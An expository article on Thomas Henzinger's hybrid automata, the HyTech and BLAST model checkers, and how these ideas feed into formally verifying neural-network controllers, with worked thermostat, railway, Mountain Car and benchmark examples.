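# Thomas Henzinger's hybrid automata and model checking, and their use in verifying learned systems

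## Hybrid automata and the HyTech model checker

Thomas Henzinger (born 1962) is an Austrian computer scientist who develops methods for proving that programs, and the physical systems they control, behave as intended. He received his doctorate from Stanford University in 1991, held posts at Cornell, Berkeley and the EPFL in Lausanne, and was president of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) until 2022. Much of his early work concerns programs that control a physical system, such as a heater or a railway gate. Other researchers have since applied parts of this work to systems that contain neural networks, in some cases by rewriting the network itself as a hybrid automaton.

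The common basis is model checking, in which an engineer writes a formal model of a system and states a requirement. An algorithm then decides whether the model meets the requirement by covering all its possible behaviours, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody has tried. Many requirements are safety requirements, meaning that nothing bad must ever happen. To check one, we need only know the reachable states, which are all the states the system can enter from its initial states. The system is safe if none of them is unsafe. Otherwise the model checker can produce a counterexample, a behaviour that leads from an initial state to an unsafe one, which helps the engineer find the fault.

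An algorithm can in principle visit every state of a digital circuit, because the number of states is finite, though often enormous. This doesn't work for a program that controls a temperature, because a temperature has infinitely many possible values. Model checking such a program requires a precise model of how the program and the temperature interact, and a way to handle infinitely many states at once.

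### The definition, on a thermostat

Rajeev Alur, Costas Courcoubetis, Henzinger and his student Pei-Hsin Ho supplied such a model in *Hybrid Automata* (1993). They generalised Alur and David Dill's timed automaton, a finite graph of modes equipped with clocks, by letting variables change in more general ways than a clock does. Xavier Nicollin, Alfredo Olivero, Joseph Sifakis and Sergio Yovine published a related model in the same volume. Both groups then wrote a joint account with Nicolas Halbwachs, *The Algorithmic Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (1995). Hybrid automata were thus the work of many researchers, and Henzinger was one of the central figures.

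A hybrid automaton is a finite graph of modes in which real-valued variables change continuously within a mode and may jump when the mode switches. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, in *HyTech* (1997), explain the parts of the definition on a small thermostat:

- Variables. The thermostat has one, the temperature x, in degrees.
- Modes. There are two, on and off.
- Flow conditions, which state for each mode how the variables may change. With the heater on, x' = 5 − x, where x' is the rate of change of x in degrees per minute. With the heater off, x' = −x.
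- Invariant conditions, which state how long the system may stay in a mode. Here both modes require 1 ≤ x ≤ 3.
- Initial conditions. The heater starts on, at x = 2.
- Jump conditions, which state when a switch may occur and what it does to the variables. The heater may go off at x = 3 and come on at x = 1, and neither switch alters the temperature.

The full definition also attaches event labels to the switches, so that two automata can switch together. A state is a mode and a value for each variable, such as (on, 1.5). A run of the thermostat alternates between flows, in which time passes and the mode stays the same, and jumps, which take no time.

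A jump condition allows the system to switch modes, but only the invariant forces it to, because the system cannot stay in a mode whose invariant no longer holds. In the thermostat example from *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996), the heater may come on once the temperature has dropped below 19 degrees and must come on by 18. A proof about that automaton covers every real device that switches between those temperatures, which is useful when nobody knows the exact switching point.

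### Computing the reachable states

HyTech, the model checker that Henzinger, Ho and Howard Wong-Toi built, represents an infinite set of states with a finite list of linear inequalities. For example, the inequality 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 describes infinitely many temperatures. With several variables, a group of such inequalities defines a polyhedron, and HyTech stores one or more polyhedra for each mode.

To find the reachable states, HyTech starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state that the system can enter from the current set by a single flow or a single jump. If a round adds nothing new, the set contains exactly the reachable states, and HyTech checks whether any of them are unsafe.

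Each round must again produce a set that linear inequalities can describe, so HyTech accepts only linear hybrid automata. All conditions in these automata are linear inequalities, and the flow conditions may contain the rates of change but not the variables themselves. A clock (x' = 1) and a drifting clock (x' between 0.9 and 1.1) both qualify. The thermostat's x' = 5 − x does not, because it contains x, although a control engineer would call that equation linear. Under this restriction, the permitted rates depend only on the mode. If some curve leads from one point to another within a mode, a straight line therefore does too, and the set of all points on such lines is again a polyhedron.

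### Where decidability ends

The loop may never stop. It is guaranteed to stop for some kinds of hybrid automata, because their infinitely many states fall into finitely many classes whose members behave alike.

In a timed automaton, the basic case, all variables are clocks and all conditions compare clocks with constants. If two clocks are both between 0 and 1 and the second is ahead, the second will reach 1 first, whatever their exact values. All such states in the same mode therefore allow the same sequences of switches, though not necessarily at the same times, and can be treated as one class. If all constants are whole numbers, which a change of time unit can ensure, a state's class depends only on its mode, the whole-number part of each clock, and the order of the fractional parts. A clock's exact value no longer matters once it exceeds the largest constant, so the number of classes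 is finite and an algorithm can explore them like the states of a circuit.

In his 1996 survey, Henzinger extends the guarantee to rectangular automata, where each variable's rate may lie anywhere in a fixed range, as long as the range is the same in every mode and the conditions do not compare variables with each other. The proof replaces each variable with two, one that follows its lowest possible value and one that follows its highest. Both change at a constant rate, and the argument about classes applies again with small changes. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) use "rectangular" more broadly, to include automata whose ranges differ between modes. The guarantee then also requires that a variable receive a new value whenever its range changes.

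Slightly beyond this boundary, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every automaton of the class. A stopwatch is a variable that runs at rate 1 in some modes and stands still in others. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding just one to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable, where an earlier result had needed three. Their proof makes such automata imitate two-counter machines, which are programs that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers. These programs can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one of them halts. An algorithm for reachability would decide exactly that, so none can exist. Grouping states that behave alike into classes also fails for some automata whose rates change with the mode, because no two of their states behave alike and each forms its own class.

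This matters in practice because measuring accumulated time, such as the minutes a heater has run, requires stopwatches. HyTech accepts automata from both decidable and undecidable classes, so it may run forever. If it stops, its answer about the linear model is correct. Henzinger and colleagues saw little practical loss in the lack of a termination guarantee, since such a guarantee doesn't help an engineer whose computer has run out of memory.

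The argument is fair, but the user may still have to help the search end. In *A User Guide to HyTech* (1995), Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi report that the search ended on most of the examples they tried, but they also describe one where it did not. A gas burner may leak for up to one second at a time, with at least 30 seconds between leaks, and after the first minute it must have leaked for less than a twentieth of the total time. Searching forward from the initial states never ends. Searching backward from the unsafe states ends after seven rounds, provided the user has added the seemingly pointless conditions that no clock is negative. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi concede that it is hard to tell in advance which direction will work.

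### The thermostat worked through

Suppose the heater must run for less than two thirds of the first hour. The temperature alone is not enough to determine how long the heater has been on, so Henzinger and colleagues add a clock y for the elapsed time and a stopwatch z that runs only while the heater is on, both in minutes. The unsafe states are those with y = 60 and z ≥ 40. With these variables, the model falls in the class for which the search is not guaranteed to end, so the researchers also limit y to 60 to ensure that it does.

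The flow conditions still have to become linear. Between 1 and 3 degrees, the expression 5 − x lies between 2 and 4, so the heating equation is replaced by the looser condition that x' lies in the range [2, 4]. For cooling, the range is [−3, −1]. This is called a linear phase-portrait approximation. It is an over-approximation, meaning that the simpler model allows every behaviour of the original and perhaps others. A proof that the simpler model is safe therefore also holds for the original. A counterexample found in the simpler model may be spurious, because the original may not allow that behaviour.

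The loop now runs as follows. The only initial state has the heater on, with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 0. After t minutes of heating, the temperature is between 2 + 2t and 2 + 4t, and both y and z equal t. Eliminating t yields the first new set:

2 + 2z ≤ x ≤ 2 + 4z, with y = z and x ≤ 3.

In the next round HyTech adds the jumps. The heater can go off only at x = 3, which satisfies the inequalities when z is between 1/4 and 1/2. The temperature then takes between 2/3 and 2 minutes to fall to 1 degree, the heater comes on again, and the cycle repeats. After 73 iterations no new states appear. None of the reachable states is unsafe, which proves the requirement for the simpler model and hence for the original thermostat.

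HyTech can also compute the maximum time the heater may run, which is 36 minutes. In the relaxed model, heating from 1 to 3 degrees takes at most one minute (at 2 degrees per minute), and cooling back takes at least 2/3 of a minute (at 3 degrees per minute), so the heater can be on for at most three fifths of the time.

The actual thermostat cannot do this, because it heats faster than 2 degrees per minute until it is about to reach 3 degrees. To recover some of the lost precision, Henzinger and colleagues split the heating mode at 2 degrees. The range of heating rates is [3, 4] below that point and [2, 3] above it. Heating from 1 to 3 degrees now takes at most 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of a minute, and the bound drops to 33 1/3 minutes. More splitting would lower it further, but every split adds modes, so the analysis requires more computation.

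This example is small enough that we can solve the equations and see how far off these bounds are. Starting from 2 degrees, the temperature during heating is 5 − 3e^(−t), which reaches 3 degrees after ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 minutes. Cooling from 3 to 1 degree follows 3e^(−t) and takes ln 3 ≈ 1.099 minutes. Heating from 1 to 3 degrees follows 5 − 4e^(−t) and takes ln 2 ≈ 0.693 minutes. A full cycle of cooling and heating therefore lasts ln 6 ≈ 1.792 minutes. After the first 0.405 minutes, 33 full cycles fit into the hour, and the remaining 0.47 minutes fall into a cooling phase. The heater therefore runs for 0.405 + 33 × 0.693 ≈ 23.3 minutes of the hour.

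| Model of the thermostat | Heating time in the first hour |
|---|---|
| Relaxed flows, one heating mode | at most 36 minutes |
| Relaxed flows, heating mode split at 2 degrees | at most 33 1/3 minutes |
| Clock translation, times rounded to 1/100 minute | at most 23.51 minutes |
| Exact solution of the equations | about 23.28 minutes |

The third row uses clock translation, another technique from the same paper. It replaces the temperature with the time since the last switch, which determines the temperature. Clock translation is far more precise here, but it works only if the equation for the variable has a suitable form and the variable's value at each switch is known.

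An error of nearly 13 minutes does no harm when the limit is 40 minutes, but with a limit of 30 minutes, both relaxed models would have raised a false alarm about a thermostat that meets the limit. A false alarm also occurs in the demonstration of HyTech's error reports. When HyTech checks whether the heater can run for two thirds of the first two minutes, it prints a run of the relaxed model in which this happens: slow heating for 0.5 minutes, fast cooling for 0.67, and slow heating for 0.83. According to the exact equations, the heater runs for only about 0.9 minutes in that time, so the counterexample is spurious. HyTech's users had to notice this and refine the model themselves, a step that later tools automate by using the counterexample.

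### From yes or no to a design value

Engineers often want to know which values of a design parameter are safe before they have a finished design to check. HyTech treats such a parameter as a variable whose value never changes. It computes the reachable unsafe states as before, then eliminates all other variables from the inequalities. The resulting condition describes the unsafe values of the parameter, and its negation describes the safe ones.

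Henzinger and colleagues demonstrate this on a railway crossing. One automaton models the train and another models the gate's controller. HyTech combines them into one automaton, in which each mode pairs a mode of the train with a mode of the controller. The event labels ensure that the controller receives a signal at the moment the train passes a sensor. The train then travels at 35 to 50 metres per time unit. The controller closes the gate 5 time units after the signal, measured by a clock that may run up to 10% fast or slow. The gate must be closed whenever the train is within 10 metres of the crossing.

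With the sensor 1000 metres away, the system is safe. HyTech then computes that it is safe if and only if the distance is greater than 287 7/9 metres. This is easy to confirm by hand. A clock running at 0.9 of its proper speed needs 5/0.9 time units to count to 5. In that time the fastest train covers 50 × 5/0.9 = 277 7/9 metres, and adding the 10 metres around the crossing gives 287 7/9. Unlike the 36 minutes for the thermostat, this value is exact for the given model, because the speeds were ranges from the start and the model did not have to be relaxed.

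The user guide also analyzes Fischer's protocol, in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. A process that wants access writes its number into a shared variable, waits, and proceeds if its number is still there. Let a be the longest time that writing takes and b the shortest wait, each measured on the process's own clock. One clock runs at 0.8 to 1 times the proper speed, the other at 1 to 1.1 times. HyTech took under four seconds on a workstation of the time to find that the two processes can never use the resource together as long as a < 8b/11. This bound again comes from the worst case, in which the slow process needs a/0.8 in real time to write and the fast one waits for only b/1.1.

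### Limits and successors

HyTech's users applied it to systems including a Philips audio protocol, an aircraft landing gear and a steam boiler. Their models had to stay small because combining components multiplies the number of modes, and Henzinger and colleagues recommended numerical tools for systems whose difficulty lies mainly in the continuous part. HyTech's successors, PHAVer and SpaceEx, also accept flow conditions such as the thermostat's x' = 5 − x. *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, by Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella, describes the same basic loop in all three tools and reports that speed has improved by several orders of magnitude since HyTech. PHAVer is no longer maintained, according to Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory that lists it, but SpaceEx's input format is still used, for instance in the recent verification tool VeriLHyS by Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri.

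## Neural-network controllers analysed as hybrid systems

A neural network can serve as the controller in a hybrid system. It reads measurements, such as a car's position and speed, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Training sets the weights, so there is no written rule for an engineer to read and check.

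Many tools can prove facts about such a network on its own, for instance that all inputs in one range lead to outputs in another. As Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), this does not show that the closed loop is safe, meaning the controller together with the physical system it steers. Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a network must drive a weak car up a steep hill, shows why. At each step the car's position p and velocity v change as follows:

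new p = p + v

new v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

Here u is the network's command, a number between −1 and 1. The engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. A proof that u always stays between −1 and 1 does not show that the car will reach the top, because that depends on about a hundred commands in a row. The network computes each command from a position and velocity that its earlier commands helped to produce.

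Errors also carry over from one step to the next, because a slightly wrong command leads to a slightly wrong state, which is the network's next input. If the physics enlarges a deviation by 5% per step, the deviation is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. An analysis that over-approximates has the same problem. If its range of commands is a little too wide, its range of states is too wide as well, and the next range of commands is wider still.

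### Verisig: the network as a hybrid automaton

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) handled the loop by turning the network into a hybrid automaton. Its co-authors include Rajeev Alur, who introduced hybrid automata with Henzinger and others in 1993. The method applies to networks whose neurons use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and, with small changes, to those that use the similar function tanh.

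The method rests on the fact that the slope of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is x. Let a variable g start at 1/2 and follow

g' = x·g·(1 − g).

At time t, g equals σ(x·t), so after one time unit it equals σ(x), the neuron's output. For x = 2, g initially rises at a rate of 0.5, then slows and ends at about 0.88. The calculation is now a flow, which tools for hybrid automata can already analyse, although the intermediate values have no meaning in the network.

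Each layer becomes a mode in which every neuron has two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for g. A clock forces a jump after one time unit. The jump computes the next layer's weighted sums from the final values of g, resets every g to 1/2 and restarts the clock. An initial mode loads the inputs, and the last layer, which is usually only a weighted sum, needs no flow. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output.

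Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two hidden neurons and two inputs, one between 2 and 3 and the other between 1 and 2. The first jump gives weighted sums between 0.9 and 1.4 for the first neuron and between 0.9 and 1.5 for the second. One time unit later, the neurons' values of g lie between 0.71 and 0.80 and between 0.71 and 0.82. The output is three times the first value plus five times the second, so it lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

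The physical system, called the plant, has its own hybrid automaton. Combining the two automata gives a model of the closed loop. When a new command is due, physical time stops, the network's automaton runs through its modes to produce the command, and the plant then continues under it.

HyTech could not analyse this model, because the flow condition multiplies variables together. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, a tool for non-linear hybrid systems. It encloses the reachable states in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval. Like the relaxed thermostat model, this enclosure is an over-approximation.

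### Decidability for sigmoid networks

The sigmoid contains an exponential, so decidability is again in question. Ivanov and colleagues studied decidability for the network alone, with polynomial conditions on its output.

The problem is decidable for networks with one hidden layer and a range for each input. The proof removes the exponentials by substitution. If y₁ = e^(−x₁) and y₂ = e^(−x₂), then e^(−(3x₁ + 2x₂)) is y₁³·y₂². Rescaling makes all the weights whole numbers, so the problem becomes a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, for which Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure. The theorem also requires certain exponentials of the network's constants and input limits to be rational, which arbitrarily small changes to the network can ensure.

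With two or more hidden layers, exponentials appear inside other exponentials, so the substitution no longer works. The problem is then decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. The conjecture was unproved when the paper appeared in 2019. Without it, the problem is still decidable if the algorithm may relax every condition by a small fixed amount.

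None of this guarantees an answer for the closed loop, since reachability for non-linear hybrid systems is undecidable in general. Flow\* offers no such guarantee either. Ivanov and colleagues chose it because it could handle a few hundred variables, whereas dReach, which offers a weaker guarantee, could handle only a few dozen.

### Two verified controllers

For Mountain Car, Ivanov and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The usual standard for success is an average reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each command deducts up to 0.1. They set out to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Because the network behaves very differently from different starting positions, they split this range into 13 parts and analysed each separately.

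The proof succeeded for 12 parts, taking 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. It failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59. A simulation from −0.6 gave a reward of only 88, so the controller does miss the target from there. A controller can therefore pass the usual test on average and still miss the target from part of the starting range, a failure that random trials might easily not reveal.

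The other network steers a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose model has six variables. The network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and picks one of eight commands at each step. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the drone starts within 0.05 metres of its planned path in each horizontal direction, it stays within 0.32 metres of that path for 30 steps and so avoids the obstacles. They split the starting region into 16 parts, which took 11 to 59 minutes each to verify and seven and a half hours in total. Choosing among separate commands slows the analysis because whenever a set of states allows more than one command, Flow\* has to follow each of them, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

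In another experiment, on networks without a plant, the analysis time grew linearly with the number of layers, up to ten layers of 128 neurons. A method that translates the network into an optimisation problem was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

### Neural abstractions

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use hybrid automata to verify systems that need not contain a neural network. They train a network to imitate a system's difficult physics, then use that network as part of the proof. They take the notion of a hybrid automaton from Henzinger's 1996 survey, and they list the linear phase-portrait approximations of Henzinger and Wong-Toi among the earlier methods of this kind. Giacobbe had also written several papers with Henzinger.

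The networks use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. While the on/off pattern stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Each pattern that can occur becomes a mode, its invariant is the polyhedron of states that produce the pattern, and its flow condition is that linear function. The system changes mode when it crosses from one polyhedron into the next.

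The network only approximates the physics, so a proof also needs a bound on its error. A constraint solver searches the whole region of interest for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and training continues. Otherwise the bound is certified, and adding an unknown disturbance of up to that size to the flow conditions makes the automaton an over-approximation of the original system.

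One of their test cases, a water tank whose level follows x' = 1.5 − √x, is simple enough to do by hand. Take the network

N(x) = 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.25).

For levels between 0 and 2 the first neuron is always on, so only two of the four patterns occur. Below 0.25 the rate is 1.5 − 2x, and above it is 1.125 − 0.5x. The error is never more than 1/8. The level starts at 0.01 or less, and the requirement is that it stay below 2 for two time units. Even if the disturbance always pushes the level up by the full 1/8, it reaches only about 1.6 in that time, which proves the requirement. (The true level is about 1.3.)

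Henzinger and his colleagues relaxed and split the thermostat in the same way, but training now determines where to split. For a model of a jet engine, trained networks with about 9 pieces had an average error bound of 0.11, compared with 1.33 for a regular mesh of 8 pieces.

Abate and colleagues analysed the resulting automata with SpaceEx, one of HyTech's successors, and compared the results with Flow\* on six small models:

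| Model | Variables | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 26 | 8 | proved in 215 s | proved in 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | proved in 219 s | proved in 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 28 | 12 | proved in 308 s | error grew too large |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | proved in 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | proved in 19 s | no result |
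| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 22 | 32 | proved in 59 s | no result |

Flow\* is much faster where it works. It fails on the last three models because it relies on derivatives, and the slope of a function such as √x is infinite at 0. Neural abstractions need only the function's values, so they avoid this problem.

The method was tested only on models with at most three variables, and certifying the error took most of the time on the three slowest. Training can also fail. With 10 neurons, only half of the runs on the exponential model reached an error of 0.5 within five minutes. Larger networks fit better but produce more modes, which slows SpaceEx down. The translation also does not apply directly to neural controllers, because a controller usually issues commands at fixed intervals, while the network in a neural abstraction acts continuously.

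### What current tools can verify

The ARCH-COMP competition, which has had a category for neural-network controllers since 2019, gives a fair picture of the field. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. The plants have between 2 and 12 variables, and no network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. A selection of the results:

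| Benchmark | Plant variables | Network | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
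| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | no tool proved it |

The tools also refute requirements. Three of them found a run in which the airplane benchmark, with 12 variables, leaves its safe region.

The tools usually fail because they lose precision. The report marks such cases "unknown" and lists no time-outs. On the docking task, simulated runs look stable, but the set of states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only non-linear one. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower than required. In the CartPole benchmark, the network must balance a pole on a cart for 10 seconds and issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so errors can pass through the control loop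 500 times. Only CORA obtained a proof, and only with the starting ranges shrunk to 40% of their width.

The two navigation rows suggest that training can matter as much as the choice of tool. The two networks have the same size and task, but one was trained on whole sets of states at a time rather than on single states. CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times faster than the other.

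Results also depend on how the controller is modelled. Three tools prove that a pendulum meets its requirement, while immrax finds a violation. The results are compatible because immrax models the network as reacting continuously, while the other tools model it as issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds.

Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks and counted only one more verified case than the year before. In 2026 the set of solved cases hardly changed, although JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

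### Where the methods come from

Most neural-network verification has roots outside hybrid automata, including constraint solving and bound propagation. A constraint solver receives the network as equations and inequalities, in which every ReLU neuron is either on or off, and searches for an input that violates the requirement. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues described this as the established approach and noted that it does not extend easily to a plant with non-linear physics. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits on each neuron's output.

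The tools in the competition treat the network in the second way, or with closely related techniques. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, a verifier for standalone networks, and immrax uses the same family of linear bounds. CORA and JuliaReach pass sets of values through the layers as zonotopes, which are symmetric polyhedra that take little computation to transform (CORA's version also allows curved sides). Verisig took part in earlier years, but no tool in the 2025 or 2026 edition rewrites the network as a hybrid automaton.

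Hybrid-systems methods remain important for analysing the plant, which CROWN-Reach does with Flow\* and JuliaReach does with its own Taylor models. CROWN-Reach also keeps the link between state and command in symbolic form. If it passed on only a range of commands, the analysis would lose, for example, the fact that a car brakes hardest when it is closest to the car in front, and would have to include collisions that cannot happen. NNV's developers combine it with HyST, a translator for hybrid automata, and cite a 2016 paper that Henzinger co-wrote. This connection to Henzinger's work is much looser than in Verisig or neural abstractions.

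### Safety without a time limit

All the closed-loop proofs above cover a fixed period, which is enough for a task that ends, such as driving up a hill, but can mislead when a system keeps running. The water tank provably stays below level 2 for two time units, but its level tends towards 2.25, and solving the equation shows that it passes 2 after about 5.75 time units. Teuber and colleagues make the same objection about cruise control, whose safety should not depend on the length of the trip.

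VerSAILLE separates the physics from the network. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state, but not which of them to choose. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations under conditions that keep the car safe. An engineer proves once, in a formal logic for hybrid systems, that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. The proof uses an invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave under any allowed command. In this example, these could be the states where the gap to the car ahead is longer than the braking distance.

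The remaining step is to show that the network outputs an allowed command in every state of the invariant. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs. Such a check could not establish safety by itself, but it is sufficient here because the envelope already accounts for the feedback through the physics.

The conditions are usually non-linear (braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed), but fast network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues therefore add a procedure called Mosaic, which splits the question into linear pieces and checks possible counterexamples exactly. They used it to prove that an aircraft collision-avoidance network is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. For unsafe scenarios, they mapped all the regions where the network breaks the rule.

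VerSAILLE needs a proven envelope before it can start, and such envelopes exist mainly for well-studied problems such as cruise control and collision avoidance. A network that leaves the envelope may still be safe, so a failed check does not establish whether the network is safe. Its logic describes hybrid systems as programs instead of automata, so VerSAILLE parallels Henzinger's approach rather than applying it.

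## BLAST and learning from counterexamples

Henzinger built BLAST, a model checker for C programs, at Berkeley with Ranjit Jhala, Rupak Majumdar and Grégoire Sutre. It automates the refinement that HyTech left to its users. BLAST uses each spurious counterexample, an error path that the actual program cannot follow, to determine what to add to its model. Henzinger later worked with other colleagues on a similar iterative method for neural networks, which uses counterexamples to correct a proposed proof of safety.

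### The loop on a short program

Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, explain the method on a program that contains this loop:

```
do {
    lock();
    old = new;
    if (*) {
        unlock();
        new++;
    }
} while (new != old);
unlock();
```

A lock gives one part of a program exclusive use of a resource. The program must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. The star stands for a condition that the analysis ignores, so the program may take either branch. The code is correct only because of the two numbers, new and old. If the program releases the lock inside the loop, it also increases new, so the numbers differ and the loop takes the lock again.

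BLAST tracks a few predicates rather than the values of all variables. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. BLAST's model allows every behaviour consistent with these predicates, so it over-approximates the program. Suppose that BLAST starts with a single predicate, "the program holds the lock", which is initially false.

1. BLAST searches for a path to an error. The program takes the lock, releases it inside the loop, leaves the loop and releases the lock again, which is an error. The model allows this path because it contains nothing about new and old.
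2. BLAST tests whether the real program can follow the path, working backwards from the error. To leave the loop, the program needs new = old. Before new++, this means new + 1 = old. Before old = new, it means new + 1 = new, which is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. BLAST derives a new predicate from the reason. The theorem prover's proof that the path is impossible depends on whether new = old, so BLAST tracks this as well.
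4. BLAST searches again. If the program releases the lock inside the loop, new and old now differ, so it must return to the start of the loop without the lock. BLAST has already explored that situation and stops there. If the program keeps the lock, new and old are equal, and it leaves the loop and releases the lock correctly. No path to an error remains.

If the test in the second step succeeds, BLAST has found a bug and reports the path.

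### What BLAST added to SLAM

Edmund Clarke and colleagues had described this loop in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Microsoft's SLAM project had used it to find bugs in device drivers. Earlier tools built a new model of the whole program after every refinement and searched it from the beginning. BLAST keeps its existing model and refines it only from the point where the spurious path becomes impossible, a method called lazy abstraction. The full example contains a second loop that needs a predicate about another variable, and BLAST tracks that predicate only there.

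A later version of BLAST also chooses predicates more precisely, as Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007) explain in *The software model checker BLAST*. It cuts the impossible path at each point and computes an interpolant for each cut. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the steps before the cut, contradicts the steps after it, and mentions only variables that both parts share. In the example, a cut just after old = new gives the interpolant new = old, and a cut after new++ gives new ≠ old. Each interpolant contains the facts BLAST must track at that point to rule out the path.

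In the 2002 experiments, BLAST proved simple requirements for six programs of 40 to 6,473 lines, each in under six seconds. The longest, a Windows floppy-disk driver, needed five predicates. A simplified serial driver needed 28, of which BLAST tracked at most 18 at one point. For one Linux driver, the researchers had not modelled a system crash, so BLAST first reported an error on a path where the system would already have crashed. After they corrected the requirement, the proof succeeded. By 2007, BLAST had verified programs of up to about 50,000 lines.

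The loop may also keep adding predicates forever. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite set of predicates is enough to prove a program safe. They also proved that the loop ends if the states fall into finitely many classes whose members behave alike, as in timed automata, and the predicates describe those classes. Programs with arrays often cause trouble because BLAST cannot express a statement about all the elements of an array at once, so it may add facts about one element after another.

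Even when BLAST completes a proof, it treats C's integers as unbounded, so it can miss an error that occurs only when a number grows too large for the memory that stores it.

Beyer and colleagues used BLAST to reduce the slowdown caused by memory-safety checks. A tool called CCured inserts a check before every pointer access that it cannot prove safe. In nine test programs, 1,553 checks were left after CCured had removed the redundant ones. BLAST proved that 854 of them could never fail, so they could be removed. For another 157 it found a path on which the check fails, often because the programmer had not tested whether a memory allocation succeeded. It ran out of time or memory on the other 542. The 699 checks that BLAST could not prove unnecessary stayed in the programs.

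### Learning a controller together with its proof

A neural controller has no variables like new and old from which a tool could pick meaningful predicates. As the previous section described, an engineer can instead supply an invariant that proves safety for unlimited time. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee train a second neural network to supply the proof.

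Their systems move in discrete steps. The next state depends on the present state, the controller's command and a random disturbance such as wind. The requirement is that the system reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with at least a given probability p. To prove it, the second network computes a certificate V, which assigns a number to every state. For p = 95%, V must meet four conditions:

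- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on all initial states.
- V is at least 20 on all unsafe states. In general the threshold is 1/(1 − p).
- From every state outside the target where V is at most 20, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

These conditions make V a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value, until the system reaches the target or V reaches 20. If V starts at 1 or less and is never negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because otherwise its average would rise above 1. V also cannot stay between 0 and 20 forever, since it keeps falling on average by at least the fixed amount. The system therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 95%, with no limit on how long it may take.

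For example, a robot stands one step from its goal, with a cliff edge three steps behind it. Each move takes it one step towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one step back with probability 0.2. If V = 3^(x − 1), where x is the distance to the goal in steps, then V is 1 at the start and 27 at the edge. After one move from the start, the expected value of V is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.87, a decrease of about 13%, and the expected percentage decrease is the same from every other position. All four conditions hold, so the robot reaches its goal with a probability of at least 95%. The actual probability is 98.8%.

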